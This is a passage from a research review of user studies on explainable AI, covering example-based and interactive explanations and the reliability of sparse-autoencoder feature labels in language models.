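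In the project's main task, participants saw explanations for four unnamed species and tried to pick the correct one. When the model's own prediction was correct, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree and 71.2% with GradCAM heatmaps, against 25% for guessing. When the model was wrong, the success rate with heatmaps fell to 26.4%, so people seem to have recognized the species the model predicted rather than the correct one. The project did not run this test on the prototype networks' wrong predictions, so they may have the same problem.

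*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that these tasks did not accurately show how prototype networks work. HIVE hid the similarity scores, grouped the prototypes by species, and asked for fine-grained ratings of a vague concept, on which people can differ greatly. The objection about scores is fair, since a list of matches without them leaves out how the network weighs each match. But HIVE's team had simplified the display because pilot participants found the full explanations overwhelming. The scores also wouldn't show people why the network treats two patches as similar. Microsoft's advice to designers lists similarity criteria that mean nothing to users as a common pitfall of example-based explanations.

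### Counterfactuals with one value or a range

A counterfactual usually gives a single value for each variable it changes, as in "The AI would have valued this house €50,000 lower if its living area had been 95 square metres." An interval counterfactual gives a range instead, such as 90 to 100 square metres. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in an experiment with 236 online participants who estimated Dutch house prices. A third group saw importance scores for each variable, and a fourth saw no explanation.

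In the first part, participants estimated the true prices of 20 houses. For each house, they saw ten facts, the AI's predicted price and their group's explanation, if it had one. People with interval counterfactuals made significantly smaller errors than people without explanations, by 0.164 on a standardized scale. People with single-value counterfactuals made errors 0.123 smaller than people without explanations, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.079).

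These numbers don't establish either of Röber and colleagues' conclusions, that intervals improve people's understanding of the model and that they are better than the alternatives. Single values had three quarters the effect of intervals, and the difference was not significant. Participants could also improve at the task without understanding the model better. They could see the AI's prediction, so anyone whose own guesses were worse than the AI's could do better just by staying closer to it.

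The second part tested understanding more directly. Participants estimated both the true price of 20 new houses and the AI's prediction for each, which they were not shown. No group did significantly better than any other on either estimate. In the third part, participants chose whether to submit the AI's estimate or their own for each of 30 houses. The interval group chose the AI's estimate more often than the group without explanations, but not when the researchers hid three of the ten facts. The results suggest that intervals made people rely more on the AI, with no sign that they helped people predict its estimates better.

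More reliance was probably sensible here, since people tended to make larger errors when they used their own estimates. But the researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy, so they could not test whether people would have relied less on a worse one. Participants also earned only £1.50 for about 25 minutes' work, and some may have given the explanations little attention. Earlier experiments on single-value counterfactuals had mixed results too. Several found that people performed better with them, and others found no measurable gain in understanding, even though people said the counterfactuals helped.

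### Why the results conflict

The experiments disagree partly because of what they compare examples with, since examples can look good next to a poor alternative. In the meal experiment, people accepted fewer mistaken recommendations when they saw photographs than when they saw ingredient lists, but Buçinca and colleagues do not report how often people accepted them without explanations. HIVE compared its explanations with guessing. Its participants saw no species names, so a group without explanations would have had no basis for answering. The recipe experiment with the Bayesian Case Model compared prototypes only with lists of likely ingredients.

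How well people know the subject also matters. The lorikeets and the dogs came from the same classifier and the same method of choosing examples, but people could see what was wrong only in the lorikeet examples. Participants in that study also said before each question whether they knew the class, and prior knowledge accounted for roughly 1 to 6 points of accuracy. This measure was rough, and none of these experiments tested dog breeders or ornithologists.

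Examples tend to do better in studies that rely on ratings than in studies that measure understanding, but ratings can also understate how much examples help. Hase and Bansal's participants rated prototypes lowest of all the explanations for the census model, although prototypes improved counterfactual simulation the most across the two models. Participants' ratings of an explanation did not reliably predict whether they would answer the next question correctly. In the insulin study, the correlation between how well people thought they understood the system and how well they predicted its advice was −0.007. HIVE's participants rated their own understanding lower after they saw their scores.

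Predicting a model's output and judging whether that output is correct are different measured outcomes. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) connects prediction tests with the broader goal of knowing when a model is likely to be correct, but the connection seems weak for example-based explanations. Examples can show a person what lorikeets look like, though a field guide might do this just as well. She can then reject the label "lorikeet" without knowing how the network confused the two birds.

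### Persuasion and information

The second insulin experiment by van der Waa and colleagues most strongly supports the criticism that examples persuade without informing. It had 45 new participants, and this time the advice was wrong in a third of cases, which people could learn from feedback during practice. In the test, people who saw examples followed the advice significantly more often than people who saw no explanation. So did people who saw rules, though by a smaller margin. Neither group made significantly more correct decisions than the group with no explanation.

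With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement, and the group with examples did score highest. The examples also gave people a reason to trust the system, because they described only past situations in which its advice had proved correct. The result may therefore apply more to selective examples than to examples in general.

Informative examples should widen the gap between how often people accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. Two of the studies allow a rough comparison of this gap across different explanations. HIVE's figures come from a separate task with bird photographs, in which people saw one explained prediction at a time and said whether they believed it.

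| Study | Explanation | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Similar photographs | 78% | 37% | 41 |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Ingredient list | 81% | 52% | 29 |
| HIVE | ProtoPNet prototypes | 73% | 54% | 20 |
| HIVE | BagNet heatmaps | 76% | 58% | 18 |
| HIVE | GradCAM heatmaps | 72% | 67% | 5 |
| HIVE | ProtoTree prototypes | 66% | 63% | 3 |

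The rows are comparable only within each study, and the HIVE gaps are imprecise because each method was tested with only 50 people. Still, examples produced the widest gap in both studies, which counts against the view that they merely persuade. ProtoTree also explains by example but had the narrowest gap, so using examples does not guarantee a wide one. HIVE interprets the high acceptance of wrong predictions as confirmation bias. This is doubtful for ProtoPNet, because its 54% acceptance rate is close to the 50% expected if people answered at random.

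The case for examples is therefore strongest when someone has to judge a single output and can see what matters, as with the churros or the lorikeets. There is much less evidence that examples teach people how a model will behave in new cases. The main supporting result, a 9.5-point gain in counterfactual simulation, is fragile. When people cannot see the relevant difference, as with the dog breeds, similar examples can make a wrong output more convincing. Designers could reduce this risk by showing the nearest past cases whether or not the model got them right. For example, a patient would have good reason to check her insulin dose if the advice had been wrong on three of the five most similar days.

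## Experiments on interactive explanations, 2019 to 2026

A patient who sees the five past days most similar to today relies on someone else's definition of similarity. If she could change the situation herself and watch how the advice changes, she could choose her own cases. She would learn most from cases that could prove her wrong, but people tend to choose cases that fit what they already believe. Since 2019, several experiments have measured the benefits and drawbacks of giving people this kind of control.

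### Learning a rule and making decisions with it

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Hao-Fei Cheng, Ruotong Wang and colleagues had 199 people use different interfaces to learn how an algorithm makes university admissions decisions. Some interfaces were static, while others let people change an applicant's details and see what the algorithm would decide. Some also displayed the algorithm's inner workings. Participants then answered questions that tested their understanding of the algorithm, and rated how well they thought they understood it.

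Interaction and a view of the algorithm's inner workings both improved comprehension. Interaction helped more but took people longer. Their trust in the algorithm did not depend on the interface or on how well they understood the algorithm.

The extra time is a drawback, but it may also be part of the reason people learned more. A group that used static explanations and spent equally long on the task would show how much the controls themselves contributed. How much the extra time matters also depends on the user. Someone trying to understand a single refusal can probably spare a few minutes, but a loan officer with a hundred applications can't spend that long on each one.

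People who understand an algorithm better don't necessarily make better decisions. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) studied people who made predictions with a model's help. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend in two tasks and guessed people's professions from short biographies in a third. In the interactive versions, they could change the input and see how the model's prediction changed.

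Liu, Lai and Tan suspected that earlier experiments had given people too little chance to help. Those experiments usually drew their test cases from the same kind of data as the training cases, where a model is most accurate. Someone who is right 65% of the time can do little to improve on a model that is right 85% of the time, but she might help if the model's accuracy falls to 60% on unfamiliar cases. The researchers therefore tested people both on cases like the training data and on cases from a different distribution, such as defendants of a different age group. People working with the model came closer to its accuracy on the unfamiliar cases than on the familiar ones.

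People found interactive explanations more useful, but their decisions improved little, if at all. In the reoffending tasks, they were also more likely to fixate on age and race, and less likely to identify the variables that mattered most to the model. We would expect this pattern if people tested only their first guess.

### Editing a heartbeat

Doctors might use such controls better than lay people, because they know which changes ought to matter. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 11 physicians and 3 medical students recruited through personal and professional networks. A neural network classified single heartbeats from electrocardiograms as normal or as one of three abnormal kinds. It was right 98.3% of the time overall but only about 70% on the two rarest kinds.

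The interface retrieved the 50 training heartbeats closest to the new one in the network's last hidden layer, an approach Caruana and colleagues had proposed in 1999. It drew them as a row of coloured dots in order of similarity, and participants could brush over dots to overlay their heartbeats. Widely differing curves were a sign that the network might have found no good match. In another version, participants could also stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of the new heartbeat and see its neighbours change. For comparison, all participants also used an interface that highlighted the parts of the heartbeat that mattered most to the prediction.

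Participants saw 12 heartbeats in each condition, and the network was wrong about 4 of them. The table shows how often participants agreed with the network.

| Explanation | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highlighted regions | 64% | 73% | −9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 70% | 48% | 22 |
| Nearest neighbours and editor | 67% | 50% | 17 |

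The neighbours seem to have reduced overreliance. The drop from 73% to 48% is large even for a sample of 14, with a standard error of roughly 9 points. With highlighted regions, seven participants started to give the right answer, then persuaded themselves that the network's wrong answer was correct. With neighbours, participants often withheld agreement because they wanted more information, so the lower figure partly reflects caution rather than correct diagnoses.

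The editor added no measurable benefit, but the study was too small to detect a modest one. Participants also always used the editor last, so practice or tiredness could have affected the result. The 2021 preprint of the same study reports that ten participants predicted what a change would do, then checked with the editor, and became more confident in the network when their predictions were right.

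One of these checks shows how a successful prediction can mislead. The network had labelled a heartbeat as ventricular ectopic, a beat that starts early in the heart's lower chambers. A participant thought the network had chosen this label because the beat was narrow. When the participant stretched the beat, the neighbours became mostly normal, and the participant felt surer of the original label. But ventricular ectopic beats are typically broad, as another participant pointed out. Unless the first participant misspoke, the edit suggested the network was using width the wrong way round, which should have made its label less convincing.

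Five participants also made edits whose effects they couldn't interpret, usually because they expected an abnormal beat and got normal neighbours. Normal beats made up 89% of the data, so the network had learned abnormal beats less precisely, but participants didn't realise this until the researchers explained it. The medical students often felt they didn't know enough to think of a test. Participants rarely used the editor when the neighbours agreed, so they were unlikely to notice when the network was consistently wrong.

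The preprint suggests letting an algorithm find the edits that change the prediction most and having doctors choose the medically meaningful ones. This would help people who can't think of a test, and might also show them edits that contradict their beliefs.

### Telling a classifier where to look

In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024), people could control which parts of a photograph a bird classifier used. The classifier finds the 50 most similar training images, divides the new photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, and compares these patches with the training images to choose a species. It then shows five training images of that species and marks the matching patches. In the interactive version, a person could select different patches, such as those covering the beak, and see a new prediction with new matches.

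Eighteen people with machine learning expertise, mostly graduate students, judged whether the original prediction was right, which it was for half of the photographs. Across 1,400 decisions, they were correct 72.7% of the time with the fixed explanation and 73.6% with the interactive one. If the decisions are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 percentage points, so the study rules out a large benefit but not a moderate one. The interactive controls also did not visibly reduce overreliance, since people accepted 40% of wrong predictions without them and 41% with them.

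Nguyen and colleagues also separated the interactive decisions by what happened to the prediction when people changed the patches.

| Original prediction | After the person's changes | Correct judgements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.8% |
| Right | Changed | 75.2% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.6% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong species | 62.1% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right species | 65.4% |

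People apparently took stability as a sign that a prediction was right, and were more willing to reject one that changed. If the published averages cover all the interactive decisions, then roughly 74% of the right predictions stayed the same, compared with about 28% to 47% of the wrong ones. Someone who accepted every stable prediction and rejected the rest would have scored between 64% and 73%. People did at least as well without the controls, so even following this rule perfectly would not have helped them.

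Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the photographs left little room for improvement, since the birds were well centred and the classifier usually attended to the right area already. Controls might help more with cluttered scenes. The participants were experts in machine learning rather than birds, so they may not have known which patches distinguish two similar species.

### Filtering, labels and editable photographs

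These experiments treat interaction as one thing, but hiding part of an explanation is very different from changing the input. Indu Panigrahi and colleagues compared several kinds in *Interactivity x Explainability*. They made mock-ups of three explanations of a bird classifier's predictions: a heatmap, a bar chart of concepts such as "wings", and a set of matching prototypes. Each came in four versions, which makes 12 in total:

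- The static version did not change.
- The filtering version had a slider that hid the less important parts of the explanation.
- The overlay version supplied missing information when the user pointed at something. On a heatmap it named the part of the bird, and on the bar chart it showed where in the photograph a concept was.
- The editing version had six menus, each offering the original and one alternative for a part of the bird, such as a red or a blue wing.

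All 24 participants tried all 12 mock-ups, with about two minutes for each. They had varying experience of machine learning and birdwatching, though all had academic or research affiliations. For each mock-up, they had to name the parts of the bird that the explanation marked as most and least important.

Participants preferred overlays to the static and editing versions, and found that they made it significantly easier to connect the picture with names for its parts. This may be partly because the task required participants to name parts of birds. An overlay makes an explanation easier to read but adds no information about how the classifier responds to other inputs.

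Editing did add such information, and 20 participants found it useful for understanding the model's reasoning. Six used it to clear up confusion about the bar chart, for example by changing a colour to find out why some concepts in the chart were crossed out. But 12 found it overwhelming. Two choices for each of six parts give 64 possible birds, and a single edit could change the picture, the explanation and the prediction at once.

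In 61 of the 72 trials with editing, participants made one change at a time and undid it before trying the next. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend that designers consider enforcing this, so that people can tell which edit caused which effect. Enforcing it would make the controls easier to use but would hide some of the model's behaviour. Suppose a classifier predicts "cardinal" whenever the wing or the crest is red. If both are red, changing either one to blue leaves the prediction the same, so a person who always undoes her edits will conclude that neither matters. She would have to change both to discover that at least one must be red. A better design might start with single edits and then suggest a few pairs whose combined effect is surprising.

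Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the four versions. With 24 participants, the study could have missed a real difference, and such ratings are weak evidence of understanding. The explanations were mock-ups, so the study could not test whether participants' conclusions were true of a working classifier. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that editing might encourage confirmation bias if people keep changing the photograph until the explanation fits what they expected.

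### Explanation by dialogue

People could ask a model questions instead of learning to use sliders and menus. TalkToModel, which Dylan Slack and colleagues published in 2023, lets a user type a question such as "What would happen if she had missed one fewer payment?" A language model translates the question into a short program. The system runs the program on the model the user is asking about and reports the result in a sentence, so the answer is calculated rather than guessed by the language model. If the translation is wrong, the calculation may still be correct, but it answers a different question from the one the user asked.

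Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard. In a disease prediction task, 73% of healthcare workers agreed they would rather use TalkToModel, and 85% of machine learning professionals agreed it was easier to use. Participants also used both systems to answer set questions about a model. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel cite the study in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) as evidence that conversation can improve performance on objective tasks. But looking up the answer to a set question is easier than deciding what to ask, and Truss and colleagues note that systems like TalkToModel assume users know which questions to ask. An applicant who thinks only income matters will not ask about missed payments, just as she would not move the slider for them.

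In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, Gaole He, Nilay Aishwarya and Ujwal Gadiraju (2025) tested how much people relied on an AI's advice when deciding on loan applications. Participants used either a dashboard of explanations or a conversational assistant. The assistant led to better understanding and more trust than the dashboard, but both groups relied too much on the AI. Giving the assistant a more capable language model increased overreliance further. The researchers suspect that explanations in either form gave people an illusion of understanding. Fluent answers may strengthen that illusion, because people who get clear replies have little reason to suspect that they asked the wrong questions.

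### What ratings of understanding can establish

Truss and colleagues' own experiment involved no dialogue and measured how well people felt they understood a model. They showed 128 people charts and heatmaps that explained seven models' behaviour, such as a chart of the variables behind a patient's risk of dying. Each person saw every chart or heatmap both alone and with a text that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol had written about it. Each time, they rated their understanding of how the model worked and their trust in its prediction from 1 to 5.

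With the text, average ratings rose from 3.61 to 3.96 for understanding and from 3.76 to 4.01 for trust. The team had registered its plan in advance, and the increase in understanding appeared in all seven scenarios. An earlier group of 63 people, who read texts by an older language model, gave similar results. The study is therefore good evidence that such texts make people feel they understand more. This matters because people may ignore a chart they find baffling.

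But the study didn't test whether anyone understood more. If a text had contained a confident misreading of its chart, people who believed it might have rated it just as highly. One could check this by including some texts with mistakes, or some that sound like explanations but contain no information about the model.

The texts also described the benefits of the explanations, because the researchers had asked the language model to say how the explanation helps real users and to include any improvements in accuracy. One text, for a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, said that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. Someone who reads this has a reason to trust the system even if they have learned nothing about how it works. People also spent only about 5% longer on the pages with text, a difference that could be due to chance, so they may have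 skimmed the text or spent less time on the chart.

Truss and colleagues report that the increase in understanding statistically accounts for nearly all of the increase in trust. The same people rated both on the same page, so anything that made them feel more positive could have raised both ratings. The admissions experiment, which measured comprehension with questions, found no link between comprehension and trust. The two results are compatible if trust depends on how well people think they understand rather than on how well they actually do. Truss and colleagues note that a logical-sounding text may create only an illusion of understanding. They recommend that designers of high-stakes systems also use comprehension checks and test whether people notice errors.

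### Generalizing from a few experts

Most interactive tools have never been tested in any of these kinds of experiment. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) examined 52 papers that present interactive visualizations for improving or understanding machine learning models, including those on LSTMVis, ActiVis, Summit, DECE and the What-If Tool. All 52 support their tool with case studies, in which an expert, one of the paper's authors or an imaginary user finds something with it. Only eight measured how well users performed. Fewer than two in five described or measured what happened to a model after someone acted on an insight.

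The studies that informed the tools' designs involved between 2 and 20 people, and in three papers the experts were the authors themselves. Several teams consulted the same experts for both design and evaluation. Many teams used familiar datasets, such as ImageNet or a standard set of handwritten digits, and counted it a success when the tool revealed a pattern that researchers already knew. This is a weak test, because a team that knows what to look for can keep adjusting a display until the pattern appears.

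Subramonyam and Hullman compare a successful case study to an existence proof. Such a study shows that a tool can help, but not that it helps on average. If a tool leads to a real discovery in one session out of twenty, a team that runs forty sessions will have about two discoveries to report, and its paper may look just like one about a tool that works every time.

The review's figures are approximate. The reviewers read 52 of the 76 papers that met their criteria, and for most papers only one of them made the judgements. The criteria also favoured papers that promised to improve models, so the sample doesn't represent all visualization research.

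Subramonyam and Hullman also give the best defence of the papers they criticize, which is that it may be premature to expect exploratory work to generalize. Much of this work aims to find out what can be built and to report what the builders learned. Visualization researchers have an established method for this, the design study, in which a team works closely with a few experts on a real problem. A controlled experiment on a prototype that will soon change might teach little. But many of the papers present their case studies as evidence that human insight improves machine learning, or cite earlier case studies as proof of great success.

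Subramonyam and Hullman recommend that authors report which data they used, where users got confused, how long people needed to learn the tool, and how much effort it took to find the published examples. Reporting that effort would help readers judge whether the tool reliably produces good examples or the published ones were lucky finds. The LSTMVis team came closest to doing this. They said they had explored many analyses before choosing which to present, but didn't say whether they needed that many to find good ones.

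## Text examples as evidence about language models, 2021 to 2026

Examples can mislead people even when nobody picks them by hand. To find out what a unit in a language model responds to, researchers usually read the passages that activate it most, much as others look at the photographs that most activate a unit in an image classifier. A program finds these passages in a large collection of text, so researchers can't pick flattering ones, but they still choose the collection.

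In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much the choice of text collection can matter. They studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and looked at the 768 activations that summarize a sentence in its last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated unit 221 most asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and described an event. In a collection of novels, they described someone taking an object out of a coat or a briefcase. None of these patterns is an adequate description of the unit, because each fits the top sentences in only one collection.

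Two of the researchers, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, had earlier worked on TensorFlow Playground. To find out how common the problem was, the team had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the program had selected them.

| Ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top sentences for a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% |
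| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions did as well as units, and Szegedy's team had found the same with images in 2013. Across four text collections, annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per unit. The last row also shows how readily people see patterns, since at least one annotator found a pattern in about half of the random sets.

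Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to geometry. As with images, the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be alike. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space of activations, so a different cluster of sentences lies furthest along the same direction in each. Merging the collections would not solve this, because for most pairs of collections the activations of the two top-ten lists did not overlap at all, and a merged list would contain sentences from only one of them. Reading a separate list for each collection is safer.

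Some directions had a consistent meaning. For about 2% of the pairs of a unit and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four collections as the unit's activation rose. These were mostly words such as "is" and "can". In any single collection, 23% to 30% of pairs showed such a trend, so most trends did not hold in all four.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) addresses this problem by taking its top passages from the Pile, a large mixture of smaller text collections, and checking that each list draws on at least two of them. This check is useful but weak. The paper acknowledges that a unit might still be most active in only one kind of text, such as ordinary prose.

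### What a feature's page shows

By 2023 many researchers had turned from single units to the features of sparse autoencoders, which work for language models much as they do for vision networks. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a list of activations, h, for each token. The sparse autoencoder calculates each feature's activation as

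z = max(0, e · h + b)

where e is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. With e = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −2, a token with h = (3, 4) gives the feature an activation of 3, and a token with h = (1, 1) gives it 0. It then rebuilds h from the active features. In the classic version, training minimizes

squared error of the rebuilt h + λ × sum of all the z's

A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the rebuilt activations less accurate. In a typical setting from 2026, 2,304 activations become 73,728 possible features, of which about 160 are active at a time.

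Nobody can tell what a feature means from its list of weights, so researchers give each feature a page of examples. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published such pages in 2023. The team included Chris Olah and Shan Carter, who had worked on the activation atlas. Neuronpedia, a public website, now has pages for the features of many models. A typical page has three parts:

- The top-activating passages, with darker shading on the tokens where the feature is more active.
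- Samples from lower ranges. If the highest activation is 80, the page might show a few passages between 60 and 80, a few between 40 and 60, and so on.
- The output words that the feature makes more or less likely.

For the third part, the program multiplies the feature's direction by the direction the model uses to score each possible next word. If the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the word "music" has the direction (1, 1), the feature raises the score for "music" by 1.4 for each unit of activation. This is only the direct effect, and later layers that use the feature can strengthen or cancel it.

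The lower ranges matter because most of a feature's activity happens there. A feature active on one token in a thousand will be active 10,000 times in 10 million tokens, and the top 20 passages cover only 0.2% of those cases. When Zimmermann and colleagues tested people on units in image classifiers, accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile of activation.

### Writing and scoring labels

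With tens of thousands of features per layer, people cannot read every page. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the automated test that Chiaburu and colleagues later adapted for images. One language model writes a label from a unit's top passages, and a second uses only the label to predict the unit's activation on each token of other passages. The score is again the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

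Correlation gives most weight to strong activations. If the true values on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the second model predicts 0, 0, 9 and 0, it misses one of the two active tokens, but the correlation is still 0.97.

Predicting a number for every token also takes a lot of computation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests that require less. In detection, the second model identifies which passages contain a token that activates the feature. In fuzzing, it receives passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens activate the feature. Both tests use yes-or-no questions to evaluate the label, but the result depends on which passages the researcher includes.

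Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 passages, all of which contain quotation marks. In the 100 strongest, with an activation of 10, someone asks about a song by its title. In the next 300, with an activation of 4, the quotation marks enclose the title of a film or book, and in the weakest 600, with an activation of 1, they enclose ordinary speech. A model that reads only the top 15 passages writes the label "questions about songs". A second model then judges equal numbers of active and inactive passages against this label, and correctly rejects all the inactive ones because none is about a song.

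| How the researcher samples active passages | Share that fits the label | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the strongest | 100% | 100% |
| In proportion to activation | 36% | 68% |
| All equally likely | 10% | 55% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the same label looks perfect or nearly useless depending on the sample. The label "text in quotation marks" would score 100% in every row if no inactive passage contained a quotation. One argument for using the middle row is that a feature affects the model in proportion to its activation. But anyone who uses the label to search for the feature will encounter all 1,000 passages.

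*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on these features, reports such a drop, with significantly lower scores on random passages alone than on a mixture of top and random ones. The learned features still did better than the baselines, especially in early layers, so the top passages inflated the scores but did not account for the whole advantage.

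Researchers also use label scores to compare models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a language model in which few units are active at once, and tests labels for 100 of its units on ten active and ten inactive passages each. The average score was 0.866, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width. The test samples active passages in proportion to activation, like the middle row of the table. It therefore shows that strong activations are easier to describe in the sparse model, but provides less evidence about weak ones.

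### Can people use the labels?

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could use a feature's label to identify text that activates it. Three annotators each judged 50 features. For each feature, they saw the label and two texts on similar subjects, one that activated the feature strongly and one that didn't activate it at all, and picked the text they thought activated it. An annotator who guessed would get 25 right on average.

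| Source of the label | Average correct (of 50) |
| --- | --- |
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.67 |
| GPT-5 | 37.33 |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 |
| Neuronpedia's default labels | 31.00 |

The default labels come from GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model. With only 150 answers per method, the gap of 3 between the first two rows could easily be chance, but the gap of nearly 13 between the first and last is too large to be chance. People who rely on the default labels will therefore often be wrong about closely related texts. The active text was always a strong example, so the test doesn't show how well the labels work in the lower ranges. It also doesn't show whether a good label is better than the examples it summarizes, because no group saw the top passages themselves.

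SAEExplainer trains a language model to label features. The model receives a feature's direction in place of a word in its prompt and first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then generates several labels for a feature, another model writes short texts to fit each one, and the program measures how strongly those texts activate the feature. Further training favours labels whose texts activated the feature over plausible labels whose texts didn't.

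Neuronpedia labelled one feature broadly as code and web development, but a text written to fit that label didn't activate the feature at all. SAEExplainer labelled the same feature as the programming language Dart, and a text about Dart gave an activation of 136. The highest activation in Neuronpedia's records was 81, so its "top" passages were not close to the strongest possible input. GPT-5 had labelled another feature as verbs ending in "-s", but that feature responded to film titles containing the word "Hates". Both wrong labels are reasonable generalizations from a list of passages.

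Rewarding high activations has the drawback of favouring labels that name an extreme trigger. When He and colleagues let the program choose among more candidate labels, its labels became better at producing strong activations but worse at describing how the feature changes the model's output. Even the best labels often failed, with only 27% to 58% of the texts written from SAEExplainer's labels reaching half of the highest recorded activation, depending on the model and layer.

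*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also generates labels from a feature's direction. Once trained, the system can describe a new feature without first searching a collection of text. In the best setup, its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set, compared with 1% to 3% before training. Meng and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't make a label correct, since Neuronpedia's labels are guesses based on top passages.

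The team argues that its method can go beyond what the passages have in common because it works from the model's own representation. But the system learned from labels that other models had written after reading passages, so it may have learned those models' mistakes too. The team also still relied on text examples to show that its label "forever" was more precise than Neuronpedia's "lasting, enduring, eternal states". It went back to the top passages, where "forever" was always the most active token.

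### Random models with readable features

A label can predict a feature's activations perfectly even if the feature has nothing to do with what the model learned. To see how often this happens, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which can't predict text. In many settings, the labels for their features scored about as well as those for trained models, especially in the larger models, which had up to 6.9 billion weights. When the researchers replaced the tokens' representations with fresh random noise each time, scores fell to about chance.

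The likely reason is that a network with random weights still gives each word a consistent representation, and a sparse autoencoder can recover the word from it. Features of the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, while features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety. So "the word 'river'" may be an accurate label for a feature in a random model. The score correctly measures how well the label fits, but not whether the feature reflects learning or only the input.

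In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the sparse autoencoder. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Labels for these features scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for features trained normally. The test used passages that activated the features to varying degrees, so the scores aren't similar just because of the passages with the strongest activations.

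Training can still change the features substantially in this version. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in a perpendicular direction, which is large given that two random directions among 2,304 activations typically overlap by only about 0.02. The weights that decide when each feature is active were also free to change. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed those weights at random values instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The experiment shows that a high average score is weak evidence that training found the right directions, but it does not show that random features are as readable as learned ones.

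The team also created artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four types of sparse autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, while reproducing 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. Real features may be easier or harder to recover, but good reconstruction does not guarantee that a sparse autoencoder has found them.

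### Features that depend on the training run

People with limited time might read only the pages of the most important features, those whose removal most harms the model's predictions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that these features can be the least reliable. They trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points and checked whether each feature had a close match in another run. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

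They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values that many language models produce at a few positions, such as the first token. These values can put up to 99.9% of the variation in a layer along a single direction. The sparse autoencoder must reproduce that direction accurately, but it can do so in many ways. To produce (10, 0), for example, it could use one feature with direction (1, 0), or two with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of 8.33, so that the second components cancel out. Removing one of the two leaves (5, −6.67) or (5, 6.67), which introduces a large error in the second component. Both features then look very important, but another training run might divide up the direction differently.

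Massive activations also distort the usual measure of accuracy. In one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the sparse autoencoder reproduced 99.96% of the total variation, but about 99.89% of the total lay along the dominant direction. The autoencoder missed a third of the remaining 0.11%, which is the part most likely to carry meaning. That loss is only about 0.04% of the total, so it barely affects the overall figure.

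Delisle and Tan propose removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features with a match in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Two Gemma models were little affected to begin with. For an existing sparse autoencoder, leaving out the few features that point partly along the dominant direction worked about as well. Labels for the top features improved in five of the eight models tested, including GPT-2, but got worse or barely changed in the other three.

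With or without the correction, only 44% to 68% of all features had a match in another run. Even if a feature's page describes it accurately, a researcher who retrained the sparse autoencoder might not find that feature again.

### Training examples and their influence

None of these passages shows where a model's behaviour came from. A passage can activate a feature without having helped to create it, and the model may never have seen the passage in training. Explaining where the behaviour came from requires finding the training examples that influenced it, like the old loans behind the lender's penalty for a missed payment. Removing examples one at a time and retraining would identify them, but this takes far too much computation for a large model.

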